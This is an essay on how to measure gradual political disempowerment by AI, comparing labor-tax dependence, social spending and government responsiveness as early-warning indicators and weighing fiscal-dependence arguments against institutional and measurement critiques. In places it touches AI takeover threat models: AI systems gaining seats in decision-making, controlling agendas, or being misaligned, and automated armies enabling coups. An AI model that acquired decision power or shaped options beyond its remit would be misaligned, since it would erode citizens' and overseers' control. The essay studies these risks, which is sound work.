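# Government responsiveness to citizens as a test of political disempowerment by AI

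## The claim and the three measures

Gradual disempowerment is the claim that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, with no sudden takeover, as AI systems do more of the work that people do now. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment*, when most work on catastrophic AI risk dealt with deliberate misuse or an AI system abruptly seizing control. They argue that governments, markets and cultures serve people fairly well because none of them can run without people, and that AI could end that need. The claim is about the future and has critics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), for example, treats it as a hypothesis and criticizes the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

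The claim about governments might be testable with existing statistics. If officials serve citizens partly because the state depends on their work and taxes, then officials should serve citizens less as that dependence falls, and the change should be visible in public accounts and in the laws that pass.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people keep an institution working for them. Explicit influence is what people do on purpose, such as voting or no longer buying from a company. Implicit influence comes from the institution's need for people, whether or not anybody means to use it. A government needs workers to run the economy and its own offices, taxpayers to fund it, and soldiers and police to keep it secure. These needs put pressure on ministers even when they have no election to fear. A finance minister who lets the schools decay will collect less income tax twenty years later,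 and an interior minister who orders the police to fire on a crowd has to consider whether they will obey.

Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the implicit kind may matter more than elections do, and they think people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a state without it. For the same reason, nobody has measured how much it contributes, and elections might turn out to matter more. Its loss would also be hard to spot with a checklist of democratic institutions, because in their scenario voting continues and citizens remain sovereign in name but lose influence over the big decisions.

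### From automated work to policy that drifts

The argument about the state is a causal chain, and it goes like this:

1. AI does more of the work. Firms and public offices move tasks from people to AI systems because the systems cost less or work faster, and a firm that holds back loses ground to its competitors.
2. The labor share falls. The labor share is the part of national income that pays for work. In an economy that earns $100 and pays out $60 of it to workers, the labor share is 60 percent, which is about where Kulveit and colleagues put the US figure for the past century. A falling share need not mean falling pay. If income doubles to $200 and pay rises to $80, workers have more money than before and a labor share of 40 percent.
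3. Government revenue shifts from wages to AI profits. Income tax and payroll contributions bring in a smaller part of the total, and taxes on the companies that build, run or own AI systems bring in a larger part.
4. Officials have less reason to please citizens or to invest in them. A school no longer pays for itself through the taxes of its former pupils, and discontented taxpayers have less to withhold.
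5. Policy drifts away from what citizens want. A lasting weakening of the link between what citizens want or need and what the state does is what "decoupling" means here.

The argument from revenue to incentives relies on a comparison with rentier states. A rentier state gets most of its income from sources other than taxing its citizens, usually oil or gas. Saudi Arabia is the standard example. The resource curse is the partly disputed finding that states rich in natural resources tend to have slower growth, worse government or less democracy than comparable states. The usual example is Venezuela, which has some of the largest oil reserves in the world and whose economy collapsed in the 2010s.

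Others have repeated the comparison, not always carefully. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes a tax on the use of AI. It repeats the chain of reasoning almost step for step and urges governments to pass the tax before they lose the incentive to do so. It also describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, and the mistake matters because rich oil monarchies that spend heavily on their citizens are among the hardest cases for the claim.

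Economists have worked through the arithmetic in the middle of the chain. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, start from a government's primary deficit $b$, the deficit before interest payments, as a share of value added (roughly, national income):

$$b = s_E - \tau_L s_L - \tau_K(1 - s_L) - \tau_c(1 - s_E) - \tilde{\tau}$$

Here $s_E$ is spending on public services such as health care and education, $s_L$ is the labor share, and $\tau_L$, $\tau_K$ and $\tau_c$ are the tax rates on labor, capital and consumption. The last term covers all other taxes, net of cash benefits and other spending. If the tax rates and the share spent on public services stay fixed, each percentage point of income that moves from labor to capital adds $\tau_L - \tau_K$ points to the deficit.

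With hypothetical tax rates of 40 percent on labor income and 20 percent on capital income, a fall in the labor share from 60 to 55 percent would cut labor tax from 24 to 22 percent of total income and raise capital tax from 8 to 9 percent. Combined revenue from the two taxes would fall from 32 to 31 percent of income, and labor's share of that revenue would fall from 75 to 71 percent.

Bastani and colleagues calibrated a full model to the 27 EU countries, nearly all of which, like the made-up country, tax labor more heavily than capital. In their benchmark, capital takes over another 5 percentage points of the tasks in the market sector and 2.5 points in public services. Output grows by 12 percent, but the deficit still rises by nearly one percentage point of value added if public services keep up with what households want. Almost all of the increase in the deficit comes from the shrinking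 tax base. Wages rise even as the labor share falls, but wages fall if the capital stock cannot grow.

The model assumes amounts of automation rather than forecasting them, but it exposes a weak spot in the rentier comparison. An oil monarchy has money without taxing people much. The European state in the model collects more tax than before but a smaller share of national income, because it taxes capital lightly. That state is short of money, and it is not obvious why its officials would stop caring about the workers who still pay most of the tax. Foreign ownership worsens the shortage, because income that goes to owners abroad escapes the consumption tax and, where countries tax by residence, the capital tax too. So a country that uses AI but owns little of it could have its labor share fall without ever being able to live on AI profits. The comparison with oil fits best where a government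 can tax the owners of AI heavily or is an owner itself.

### Three measures and where they sit on the chain

Kulveit and colleagues ask for ways to detect disempowerment. For the economy, they suggest tracking the labor share and, separately, an AI share of GDP. For politics, they suggest tracking the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in legal processes and policymaking, and "the effectiveness of traditional democratic mechanisms in influencing outcomes". They leave others to develop these measures. Economists and political scientists already estimate three quantities that are close to the measures needed for the chain.

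Labor-tax dependence is the share of government revenue that comes from taxes and social contributions on work. It comes near the start of the chain, one step after the labor share. In the made-up country, it falls from 75 to 71 percent, with all other revenue left out.

Social spending is public spending on pensions, health, family support, unemployment and similar benefits. It belongs near the end of the chain, where officials decide how much to do for people whose work they no longer need. Education is counted separately because schooling, unlike pensions, pays a government back through later taxes, so the chain gives a stronger reason to expect cuts to education.

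Responsiveness is how much the chance or size of a policy change varies with public support for it. Policy is responsive if, for example, proposals with 30 percent support become law one time in ten and proposals with 80 percent support become law five times in ten. If both kinds pass three times in ten, responsiveness is zero, however good the laws are.

Responsiveness differs from congruence, which is whether policy matches what the majority wants at a given moment, whatever the cause. If 60 percent of a country wants shops closed on Sundays and the law closes them, policy is congruent, even if the law is a century old and no politician today has considered it. *Measuring representation* (Louwerse and Andeweg, 2020) describes congruence as static and responsiveness as dynamic.

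Matsusaka (2025), in *“Congruence” and “Responsiveness” in the Study of Representation*, shows that policy can have either congruence or responsiveness without the other. Suppose the minimum wage is $11 and the wage citizens prefer rises from $10 to $11. A government that raises the minimum wage to $12 has responded perfectly, but the wage is still $1 higher than citizens want. If the government ignores the change and leaves the wage at $11, citizens get exactly the wage they want.

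Responsiveness and congruence differ greatly in practice. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips 2012) estimated support for 39 policies in the US states and found that policy was highly responsive to opinion but matched the majority's view only half the time. Matsusaka compared the two measures on the same 4,192 votes, cast by state legislators on 33 laws that citizens later challenged in referendums. Legislators sided with the majority in their district 66 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from random voting. When he compared groups of legislators, the more responsive group was sometimes more congruent and sometimes less. He concludes that nobody should use responsiveness as a stand-in for congruence.

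He makes an exception for theories that predict something about responsiveness itself, and gradual disempowerment seems to be one. The theory is that citizens' wishes will have less influence on policy, which means the slope between opinion and policy should fall. Responsiveness is therefore the right thing to measure, but a fall in it wouldn't prove that citizens are getting less of what they want. Congruence could stay high for years if officials happened to share the public's preferences, even if they no longer had to follow them.

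None of the three measures covers soldiers, police or courts, although Kulveit and colleagues discuss the security forces and the legal system at as much length as taxes. A government that had automated its police but still relied on income tax could score well on all three.

### Why an early link can move alone

A change in the earlier links need not lead to a change in the later ones. Bastani and colleagues find that in their EU benchmark public services could grow by 7.3 percent in real terms without adding to the deficit, while households would want 11.3 percent. If governments held services at their old level, the deficit would fall by 1.5 points. The same shift from labor to capital could therefore leave services unchanged, slightly larger or much larger, and Bastani and colleagues do not predict which of these governments will choose. In any of these cases, dependence on labor taxes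 could fall without a cut to services. Elections, courts and parties might also keep the later links from changing after the earlier ones do, which is the main argument of those who doubt the claim.

People who accept the claim have their own reason to expect a delay. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off or get richer while their share of influence shrinks. Under relative disempowerment, a state might have less crime, more revenue and better public services than before.

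Social spending could therefore rise for a long time while the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear is under way. They also warn that large payments to citizens out of AI wealth could deepen the problem, since the state would then hold economic leverage over people who once held it over the state. This makes social spending an awkward test, because both a cut and a large increase that left citizens dependent would fit the claim. It can test the claim only if someone specifies in advance which pattern would count against it.

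The late links can also change when the early ones have not. The Hertie School's *Living standards rise as democracy and state capacity lag* (2026) reports that, in an index of 145 countries from 2000 to 2023, access to health care, education and infrastructure expanded while democratic accountability stagnated. Nearly all of that period came before AI could have replaced much labor. De Sio argues in *How three transformations blocked democratic responsiveness* that the mechanisms that made Western governments responsive have already broken down. If he is right, a fall in responsiveness after 2026 would continue an older trend, and AI would at most have added to it.

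### What an early warning has to do

A measure meant to warn of gradual disempowerment has to change before the harm occurs, change because of what causes the harm, and otherwise stay stable. Central bankers have faced a similar problem with banking crises. In *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises*, Drehmann and Juselius (2013) argue that an indicator must meet requirements for timing and stability as well as predict well. Timing matters because regulators need to act while they can still prevent some of the harm.

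Requiring a measure to move before the harm rules out more measures than it seems to. A collapse in pensions, for example, is already a harm, and it warns only of more of the same. *AI amplified democratic backsliding*, a forum post that sets out a risk index for democracies, argues that existing indices register a threat only once it has materialized, when it may be harder to reverse than in earlier eras. The post recommends watching for small early triggers instead, but these go off for many reasons.

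A measure must also change when the cause does and stay the same otherwise, and it can meet either requirement while failing the other. Labor-tax dependence would fall if AI shrank the national payroll, so it changes with the cause. But it would also fall if a parliament replaced part of its payroll tax with a sales tax, even if nobody lost their job. The number of elections a country holds is stable, but it would stay the same even in the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

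Central bankers can also test an indicator against past banking crises by counting the crises it caught and its false alarms. Nobody can do this for gradual disempowerment by AI, because there are no past cases. Oil states are the nearest substitute, but an imperfect one. If the claim is right, governments' dependence on labor taxes should fall first, and most where AI has replaced the most work. Responsiveness should weaken some time later in those same places. If responsiveness fell first, or fell equally in countries that had barely adopted AI, another cause would be more likely.

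## The case that governments respond because they need citizens' work and taxes

A fall in labor taxes can warn of worse government only if the need for those taxes helped keep government good. The fiscal-dependence view holds that it did, because governments stay responsive largely out of need for citizens' work and taxes. Scholars held versions of this view long before anyone applied it to AI, because it answers an old puzzle. As von Knebel describes it in *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026), a review of theories about the origins of democracy, the puzzle is why an elite that wants to keep its power would ever give some of it to people who have less.

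### War, taxes and the vote

The best-known version of this argument is about war. Charles Tilly, a historical sociologist, argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that European rulers fought each other almost constantly and had to get the money, food and men from their own subjects. Because subjects could hide their grain, evade recruiters or rebel, rulers bargained with them, and over centuries these bargains produced parliaments, courts and rights that nobody had planned. Tilly had already argued in a 1985 essay, *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, that many states that became independent after the Second World War got their weapons from foreign patrons in return for commodities or an alliance, so their armies grew powerful without such bargaining at home.

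Margaret Levi, a political scientist, explained in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) why even a greedy ruler benefits from bargaining with taxpayers. Forcing every household to pay requires monitoring every household. Collection is much cheaper when most people pay because they think the government is keeping its promises and their neighbors are paying too, with penalties for those who don't. Levi called this quasi-voluntary compliance. A government that breaks its promises loses this compliance, and then either collects less or spends more on collecting.

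Levi's reasoning suggests why taxes on AI profits might differ politically from taxes on wages. The state can't watch ten million wage earners, and it loses a lot if each cheats a little, so it needs their goodwill to collect the tax. Five giant companies may fight their tax bills in court for years, but the state can watch all five without the public's goodwill.

The kind of tax should therefore matter as well as the amount. *Constraints on the executive and tax revenues in the long run* (2022), a set of conference slides on 31 countries in the Americas and Western Europe, contrasts taxes on trade and natural resources with direct taxes, which need a broad base of payers and therefore a bargain with the public. It suggests that this bargain is more likely to lead to limits on the ruler. The argument gives a reason to expect a link but does not demonstrate one. It also explains why someone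 would watch the share of revenue that comes from labor taxes even when total revenue is growing.

Von Knebel's review adds governments' need for soldiers and educated workers to their need for taxes. European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, and leaders found it easier to raise large armies when they extended political rights to the men who would serve. Some of the scholars he reviews see the vote as a way to make rulers' promises credible. A ruler could promise soldiers a share of the country's wealth and break that promise once they had gone home, but it was harder to take back the vote. By the late nineteenth century, owners of capital in Britain and the United States needed educated workers, so mass education started to appeal to people who would otherwise have resented paying for it. Von Knebel notes that this argument is weakened by the fact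 that the benefits took decades to arrive and were spread across the whole economy, so no single factory owner had much reason to want mass education.

He doubts that fear of revolt was the main driver, since countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. But gun ownership seems a poor proxy for what frightened nineteenth-century governments. According to the review itself, Earl Grey, the prime minister who widened the British franchise in 1832, reportedly wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

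The review's method also biases its result. Von Knebel leaves out revolutions and considers only transitions that leaders started or helped along, arguing that these were the majority and lasted longer. He concludes that democracy grew out of the needs and preferences of elites, but a sample without revolutions could hardly have shown anything else. He also acknowledges that modern democracy is too young to provide many cases, and that other factors could explain the ones there are. Industry, mass armies, income taxes and public schools arrived in the same countries within a few generations of each other, so it is very hard to tell which of them led to the vote.

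### Why need alone isn't enough

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, stated the view most boldly in an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said, arguing that Western states have treated people well for the last 200 or 300 years because the states needed them.

In the same interview he cited North Korea to show how little control people can have over their state. That example fits his slogan poorly, because the North Korean government needs farmers, miners and a very large conscript army, and life there has still become very bad.

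The example is less of a problem for Duvenaud's longer version. He said states needed people in a particular way, because freedom, private property and self-determination were the most effective recipe for growth. On this version, being needed protects people when they are more useful free than coerced, or when they can refuse to cooperate and their refusal would hurt the state. The relevant measure would then be how much a free and educated population adds to the state's power. Dependence on labor taxes is sometimes a bad proxy for that, because a state can live entirely off the work of people it treats terribly.

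There is some evidence that freedom has benefited states. Von Knebel cites an estimate by Acemoglu and colleagues that democratization raises GDP per head by about 20 percent. He also cites democracies' long record of winning wars, though that may partly reflect their caution about which wars to start. One study of 132 countries found a link between democracy and innovation, but others found none. He thinks democracies' advantage in handling information is the one AI is most likely to erase. The Soviet Union could not process enough information to plan its economy well, but a government with advanced AI might be able to.

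### Taxes, soldiers and law

Kulveit and colleagues apply this reasoning to taxes, security forces and law. Taxes are the simplest case. A state that gets most of its revenue from AI profits has little incentive to ensure its citizens are represented.

Security forces can constrain a government because their members can refuse orders. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that even dictators rely on other people today, but that this would end if AI loyal to the dictator could perform the key functions of the state. Automated armies could also make coups more likely, including "self-coups", in which people already in office seize more power than the law gives them. A forum post, *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, similarly argues that if a government needs fewer people for surveillance, policing and war, fewer people can constrain it by refusing.

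Judges, lawyers and officials apply the law, and their judgment keeps it within bounds that other people can tolerate. Citizens also need to understand the law well enough to use it against the state. Kulveit and colleagues worry that once AI systems help to write and interpret laws, the laws could become too complex for people to follow without help. Someone who wanted to sue the government would then need an AI system to find out whether they had a case.

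These losses would make each other worse. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to give states far more influence over culture and behavior, which would make it harder for people to organize just when they have less to bargain with. Duvenaud thinks the biggest reason for hope is that citizens would have capable AI too, which could warn them and help them restrain their governments. He doubts that governments would allow it, though. A nervous government could take the widely accepted rule that AI shouldn't help people build bombs and extend it to organizing a really effective protest.

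An obvious remedy is to tax AI companies and send everyone a check, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that such payments would give the state leverage over citizens, because they shift the burden of supporting people from the economy to the state. Today a worker who loses one job can look for another, and no single employer can cut off everyone's income. If most people lived on a monthly payment from the treasury, their income would depend on the treasury continuing to pay. The payments could prevent absolute disempowerment while they lasted, but they would do little to prevent relative disempowerment.

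Duvenaud argues that if a basic income is the only income people have, they can get ahead only by persuading the government to pay their group more. Many citizens would become something like full-time activists, politics would become more volatile, and governments would have a motive to reduce the public's say. He expects states that still allow meaningful public participation to be at a disadvantage against those that don't.

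A government that gives in to whichever group campaigned hardest that month is, in one sense, extremely responsive. If Duvenaud is right, the measured link between public demands and policy might therefore get stronger for a while before it collapses. Anyone expecting a smooth decline could mistake this unstable phase for an improvement.

### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays, compares states that earn their income from AI with states that earn it from oil. It argues that powerful actors lose their incentive to invest in people when they adopt AI that can replace labor, and calls this the intelligence curse. Powerful actors here are states, companies and bureaucracies with enough resources to shape other people's lives.

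In their account, such actors care about people because people provide a return on investment, usually through taxes or profits, and because people can affect their hold on power by voting or posing a credible threat. The return on investment explains much of what people like about rich countries. A state that wants more revenue wants more productive citizens, so it builds schools and roads, runs reliable courts, protects the flow of information and offers a safety net so that people dare to start businesses. Companies behave similarly, as when Silicon Valley firms do their engineers' laundry because the engineers could leave.

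The argument applies even if people keep all their skills. The Intelligence Curse uses teachers as an example. Most parents would probably still want a human to look after their children all day, however good the AI tutor was. But the state pays for public schools, and if it gets no return from educated workers, it loses its incentive to fund teachers.

The essays give several reasons to expect AI to be worse than oil:

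- **Oil money still needs people around it.** An oil state has another source of income, but it needs people to manage the oil, staff the ministries and serve in the army. Drago and Laine expect AI and robots to replace people in all of these roles.
- **Oil runs out.** Oil rulers therefore have a long-term reason to develop other industries, and with them a productive population. AI doesn't run out, and it keeps improving.
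- **Revolt gets harder.** Some oil monarchs built welfare states because they feared uprisings. AI could let a government spot nearly every serious threat early, and cheap autonomous drones could make an armed uprising hopeless.
- **Generosity costs more.** The money for a basic income would come largely from AI companies, so a state that taxed them heavily could fall behind states that let them grow.

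These reasons vary in strength. The point about oil running out assumes that a government hosting AI companies securely controls the income from them, yet Drago and Laine expect land, energy and chips to stay valuable. A government that relies on other people's chips has less control over its AI income because it depends on its suppliers. That may not help citizens, since the government would then have a reason to please chip suppliers and data center owners. The point about revolt matters most for autocracies. Drago and Laine think democracy is probably a precondition for escaping the curse, and they accept that Norway avoided the resource curse through good institutions it had before it found oil.

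A rival explanation of why oil states stay autocratic would change the prediction. Von Knebel reviews a theory, associated with the political scientist Carles Boix, in which the owners of wealth resist democracy because they fear that poor voters will tax them. Owners who can move their capital abroad have less to fear, because a government that taxes it too heavily will lose it. An oil field can't move, so its owners hold on to power. On this account, immovable wealth would be an obstacle to democracy even if the state also taxed wages. It is unclear whether AI fits, because a data center is about as fixed as a refinery, but a company can copy a trained model to another country. Von Knebel leaves open whether data and computing power resemble oil.

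### Competition between states

One objection is that governments don't simply follow their incentives. Drago and Laine agree that cultures, governments and institutions have a lot of inertia, but argue that incentives win in the long run because states compete.

The mechanism comes from *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 paper by MacInnes and colleagues. Every technology allows a range of possible societies, which differ in how good they are to live in and how well they survive rivalry with other states. Only the competitive ones last. Suppose, with made-up scores out of ten, that the strongest society available today scores 7 for both welfare and competitiveness. A new technology makes two more societies possible, one with 9 for welfare and 7 for competitiveness, and the other with 3 for welfare and 10 for competitiveness. If states that fall well behind the strongest one get conquered or copy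 it, the world ends up with a welfare score of 3, although the technology made 9 possible.

The Intelligence Curse draws its historical case from bronze and iron. Bronze was effective but scarce, so only a small elite of chariot warriors could carry bronze weapons, and that elite dominated. Iron let states arm whole infantries, which spread power and some of the wealth. Drago and Laine argue that industry later made free and educated populations competitive, and that AI could undo this.

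The model shows that a technology can make people worse off even while it expands what is possible. It can't show that AI will do so, because that depends on scores nobody has measured. The historical changes also took generations or centuries, so they don't help much in deciding how a statistic should change by 2035. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* similarly concedes that there is no single accepted theory of which development caused democracy in the modern period, even if industry, broad taxation and mass armies all gave citizens ways to harm the government by refusing to cooperate.

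### What the holders of the view expect to see

If the view is right, evidence for it should eventually appear in the record of what governments do. *Position* predicts that governments will become far less responsive to citizens' needs, but it doesn't specify how much less or how to measure the change.

Kulveit and colleagues give no number, date or threshold for any of their political metrics. The complexity of legislation would be fairly easy to track, for example by counting words or cross-references in statutes, but laws get longer for many reasons unrelated to AI. The role of AI in government could grow sharply while ministers kept full control of policy. The influence of democratic mechanisms comes closest to what the theory is about, but using it as a test would require choosing a country, a baseline and how large a change would count.

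Drago and Laine note that corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average OECD state's revenue in 2022. They compare this with oil's share of state revenue in Norway (about 30 percent) and Saudi Arabia (75 percent), and mining's share in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (about a third). They write that when government revenues look more like those of the resource states than like the OECD average, "you'll know the intelligence curse is taking hold".

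They set no cutoff or date. One possible cutoff is the point at which a country is closer to a resource state than to the OECD average. That happens when corporate taxes reach about 21 percent of revenue if the resource state is Norway, but about 43 percent if it is Saudi Arabia. The choice of state could easily determine whether there is an alarm this decade or none at all.

The sign has other problems. It compares a tax on all company profits with income from a single resource, so a banking boom would push a country toward the threshold just as an AI boom would. The corporate share could also rise because a parliament cut its sales tax, even if revenue from wages stayed the same. And Norway is both one of the countries whose revenues are supposed to signal the curse and Drago and Laine's main example of a country that escaped it. At best, the sign shows that a government could neglect its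 citizens and still fund itself, not that it has started to neglect them.

Von Knebel comes nearest to giving a date, as he thinks large-scale automation is particularly likely in the next five to ten years. He wants people to monitor signs of autocratization carefully over that period but doesn't name an indicator. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* proposes questions to ask of any country, including who owns the productive assets, how much the state depends on broadly distributed labor and taxation, and how many people must cooperate before the government can use force. Statisticians could already use police and army payrolls to start answering the question about force, but the post doesn't suggest how small those payrolls would have to get before citizens should worry.

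## The case against the claim, the case against the test, and where the views part

Police payrolls and tax shares show how much a government needs its citizens. They can predict worse government only if that need is what keeps governments decent, and many people think governments stay decent mostly because of votes and courts. On this institutional view, elections, courts, parties and habits keep governments responsive even when revenue comes from elsewhere. Measurement sceptics may agree that people could lose influence to AI, but they doubt that the available statistics would show it happening.

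### Why inclusion might last

Defenders of institutions argue that many of the rentier states that neglect their people were poor and badly governed before they found oil. Their history shows how oil income affects a weak state, whereas much of the income from AI would go to countries that already have parliaments, independent courts and public schools. Even the classic theory of rentier states makes an exception for countries that built a capable state before oil exports began.

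Some economists doubt that resource wealth causes bad institutions. *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010), a research survey from New York University's Development Research Institute, describes work by Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte, who found that resource abundance went together with faster growth and better institutions. They argued that conflict and bad institutions make a country dependent on its resources, because people are afraid to invest in other industries and mining ends up as most of the economy.

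In online debates about the intelligence curse, people on this side list countries that earn a lot from natural resources and still have inclusive institutions, such as Canada, Australia, Botswana and Norway. Some also claim that basically no country has become less liberal after a big resource discovery, which is probably too strong. Venezuela exported oil throughout its four decades of democracy after 1958, then slid into autocracy during the high oil prices of the 2000s. Whether it counts as a counterexample depends on whether the event that matters is the discovery or the price boom. The list is also short, and people drew it up knowing how each country had turned out.

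The explanation of why inclusion lasts is better than the list. Closing schools is harder than never building them, because a government that closes 500 schools creates 500 groups of angry parents who already know each other. Once a group has rights, other groups may also defend them for fear of being next. People cite Native American reservations and Māori land as rights that survive although the holders have little economic weight. But the reservations are what remained after the United States had taken most of the land, so they show that a weak group can keep some rights but may lose a great deal first.

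Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work. The institutional explanation is that pensioners vote. The fiscal-dependence side can reply that workers support pensions because they expect to grow old themselves, which makes pensions part of the bargain with workers. Both explanations fit, and nobody can tell them apart until a country has many voters and few workers.

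Another argument is that officials would need only a little goodwill to look after citizens if AI made the economy much larger. Suppose that looking after everybody well costs 25 percent of national income today. If the economy grew to five times its size and the same care cost as much as before in real terms, it would take 5 percent. A government that barely cared about its citizens, or barely feared the next election, might still pay that. Proponents note that some consumers already pay more to avoid harming animals, which can do nothing for them in return. The comparison isn't very reassuring, since most meat still comes from factory farms. The argument also deals only with absolute disempowerment, because citizens could be comfortable and still have no say.

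### What economists and other critics doubt

Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on an economics blog, is the most direct reply from an economist to the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, and appeared within weeks of it. It rates their argument as one of the smarter ones on the subject but asks when humans were ever in control. It argues that an individual has almost no bargaining power against a whole society organized against him, with or without AI, yet societies hardly ever organize that way except against extreme criminals. It adds that AI systems in China and America also seem unlikely to collude, and that people can already copy strong models cheaply. It therefore considers "checks and balances forever" by far the likelier outcome.

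This only partly answers the fiscal-dependence view. Automating work can cause policy to drift without anyone colluding, since each firm, treasury and minister can follow its own incentives. But the observation about individuals does weaken Duvenaud's slogan that life can only get so bad when you're needed. No treasury would notice if one taxpayer vanished, so that person's direct protection comes from laws that apply to everybody, not from being needed. The fiscal-dependence side has to argue that the laws cover everybody because people are collectively valuable, which is plausible but a longer argument than the slogan.

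Another objection is to the comparison with oil. An oil field is worth roughly the same whatever its owner does, but an AI company has to keep spending to match its competitors or its product loses value. If competition keeps profits low, customers get most of the gains through lower prices, and there may be no large rent for a state to live on. That would undercut the rentier comparison, but it wouldn't be good for citizens, because companies and states would have little to spare for anyone who didn't help them compete.

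*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post that reviews the paper, grants that cultures have so far had to keep people productive to survive, and that AI would remove this constraint. But it finds the scenario convincing only if AI systems are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their owners don't share, or if a few people end up with most of the power. Otherwise, people could keep their economic influence without working by owning shares in the new economy, letting AI systems invest for them, and having the state tax the rest.

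The usual answer is that shares and tax claims are worth something only while the state enforces them. Wages also depend on enforcement to a degree, but somebody who lives on dividends or a basic income has no job to fall back on if that income stops.

Ownership also matters for the test. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that the labor share is above the wage-maximizing level in all twelve industrialized economies it covers, so a technology that lowered the share would raise pay. The estimate assumes competitive markets, so it wouldn't apply if the share fell because firms had gained market power. The paper also warns that democratic governments could become less stable if workers own little of the capital. Governments could therefore come to depend less on labor taxes while citizens grew richer, and the tax accounts would look much the same whether those citizens owned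 much of the economy or almost none of it.

### Whether votes keep their force

If citizens still have the vote, they could use it to tax AI companies and keep the schools open. The fiscal-dependence side replies that votes may lose their force once rulers no longer need the voters. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* draws on earlier research that describes a "protective belt" around democracy, in which civil society organizes pressure from below, the rule of law limits arbitrary repression, and established parties turn social demands into competition for office. The post accepts this idea but objects that these institutions "do not operate independently of the underlying distribution of power".

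A union can punish a government that ignores an election result only if its members do work that the country would miss. A court can order a minister to pay a benefit, but somebody has to carry out the order. Parties need money and volunteers, and if citizens have less to give, parties will look for donors elsewhere. This is a good argument that these institutions would become weaker links between citizens and government, but it doesn't show how fast. If the decline took sixty years, data collected over the next few decades would still appear to support the institutional view.

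Kulveit and colleagues think that oversight boards, like elections, might stay in place but struggle to control the web of AI systems that carry out policy. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud compares the future of citizens to the history of kings, who he says began with absolute power and ended as figureheads with very little freedom to act. Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, though the king has no say in what happens to the money.

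Critics reply that kings lost their power visibly. Parliament's army defeated and executed Charles I, James II fled the country, and the French executed Louis XVI, after which other monarchs had good reason to give way without a fight. If citizens lost power in a similar way, nobody would need a statistical indicator to notice. The comparison works better as a warning that a title or a right to vote can outlast the power behind it by centuries.

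There is also some doubt about what voters would ask for. Research on earlier waves of automation suggests that exposed workers often move toward right-wing populist parties, many of which don't support expanding welfare, and that compensating these workers doesn't reliably prevent this. That conflicts with the standard expectation, set out in *What is Work For?* (2026), that workers who lose out to technology will demand more public spending and support left-wing parties. AI may be different, because it also affects office work that earlier machines couldn't do.

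If the pattern holds, it is a problem for both sides. Citizens could use their votes to weaken the courts and parties that the institutional view relies on. And a government that cut benefits after such an election would be doing what its voters chose, so the fall in social spending would be a sign of responsiveness.

### What the measurement sceptics would measure instead

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, argues that many proposed measures don't separate uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. If everyone used AI to write all their code, measured adoption would be at its maximum, yet many programmers would be delighted. An artist who uses AI to realize a particular vision has gained power, while one who types a request and picks the best of twenty pictures is doing something closer to curation, but a survey would count both as AI users.

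The post has several suggestions for telling them apart:

- Researchers could interview people who use AI in a given job, or simply ask them whether they feel less in control.
- They could use formal definitions of power, which roughly count how wide a range of goals somebody could achieve from where they stand. These definitions have a known flaw. If an AI handed you a remote control for the universe without labels on the buttons, you could in principle do anything, but you wouldn't be very powerful.
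- They could check whether people can still predict what a system will do.
- They could test whether officials who approve AI decisions are only rubber-stamping them, by slipping in cases that the officials ought to reject.

Rubber-stamping is the easiest to connect to government. An official who reviews AI recommendations on disability claims might at first reject 20 in 100 of them, and later only 2 in 100. Either the recommendations have improved or the official has stopped reading them. A tester can find out which by planting 50 wrong recommendations, because an attentive official might catch 45 and an inattentive one 3. One commenter on the post warns that such tests mostly catch the failures that testers expect. An official may spot an error and say nothing for fear of liability, or report it to an office that takes a year to respond.

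This would measure whether the person who formally decides is actually deciding, which opinion, tax and spending data leave out. It would show little about the public's influence, however, because a ministry whose officials really do make the decisions could still ignore what voters want.

#### The RAND model

The most formal proposal comes from RAND, an American policy research organization. Moon and Boudreaux (April 2026) wrote in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* that "no widely accepted metrics exist" for tracking the loss of human decision-making to AI. They built a model from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. The model centers on decisive coalitions, groups whose agreement settles a question regardless of what everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

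They propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions (roughly, which groups can decide), the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them. A made-up licensing board of five people who vote by majority shows how these could change. Any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions, all made up of humans. Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways AI could reduce human agency, and each affects the board differently.

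1. **Human disenfranchisement** means that fewer people take part. If software takes over most of the work and the board shrinks to three people, any two of them can decide, and the number of minimal coalitions falls from ten to three.
2. **AI enfranchisement** means that AI systems gain decision-making power themselves. If they take two of the five seats, the minimal size stays at three and there are still ten trios, but only one of them is all human. If they take three seats, they can outvote both remaining people.
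3. **Agenda control** means that AI shapes which options people get to see. If software chooses which applications reach the board, all five people keep their votes and all three metrics stay the same, unless an auditor counts drawing up the shortlist as a decision too.

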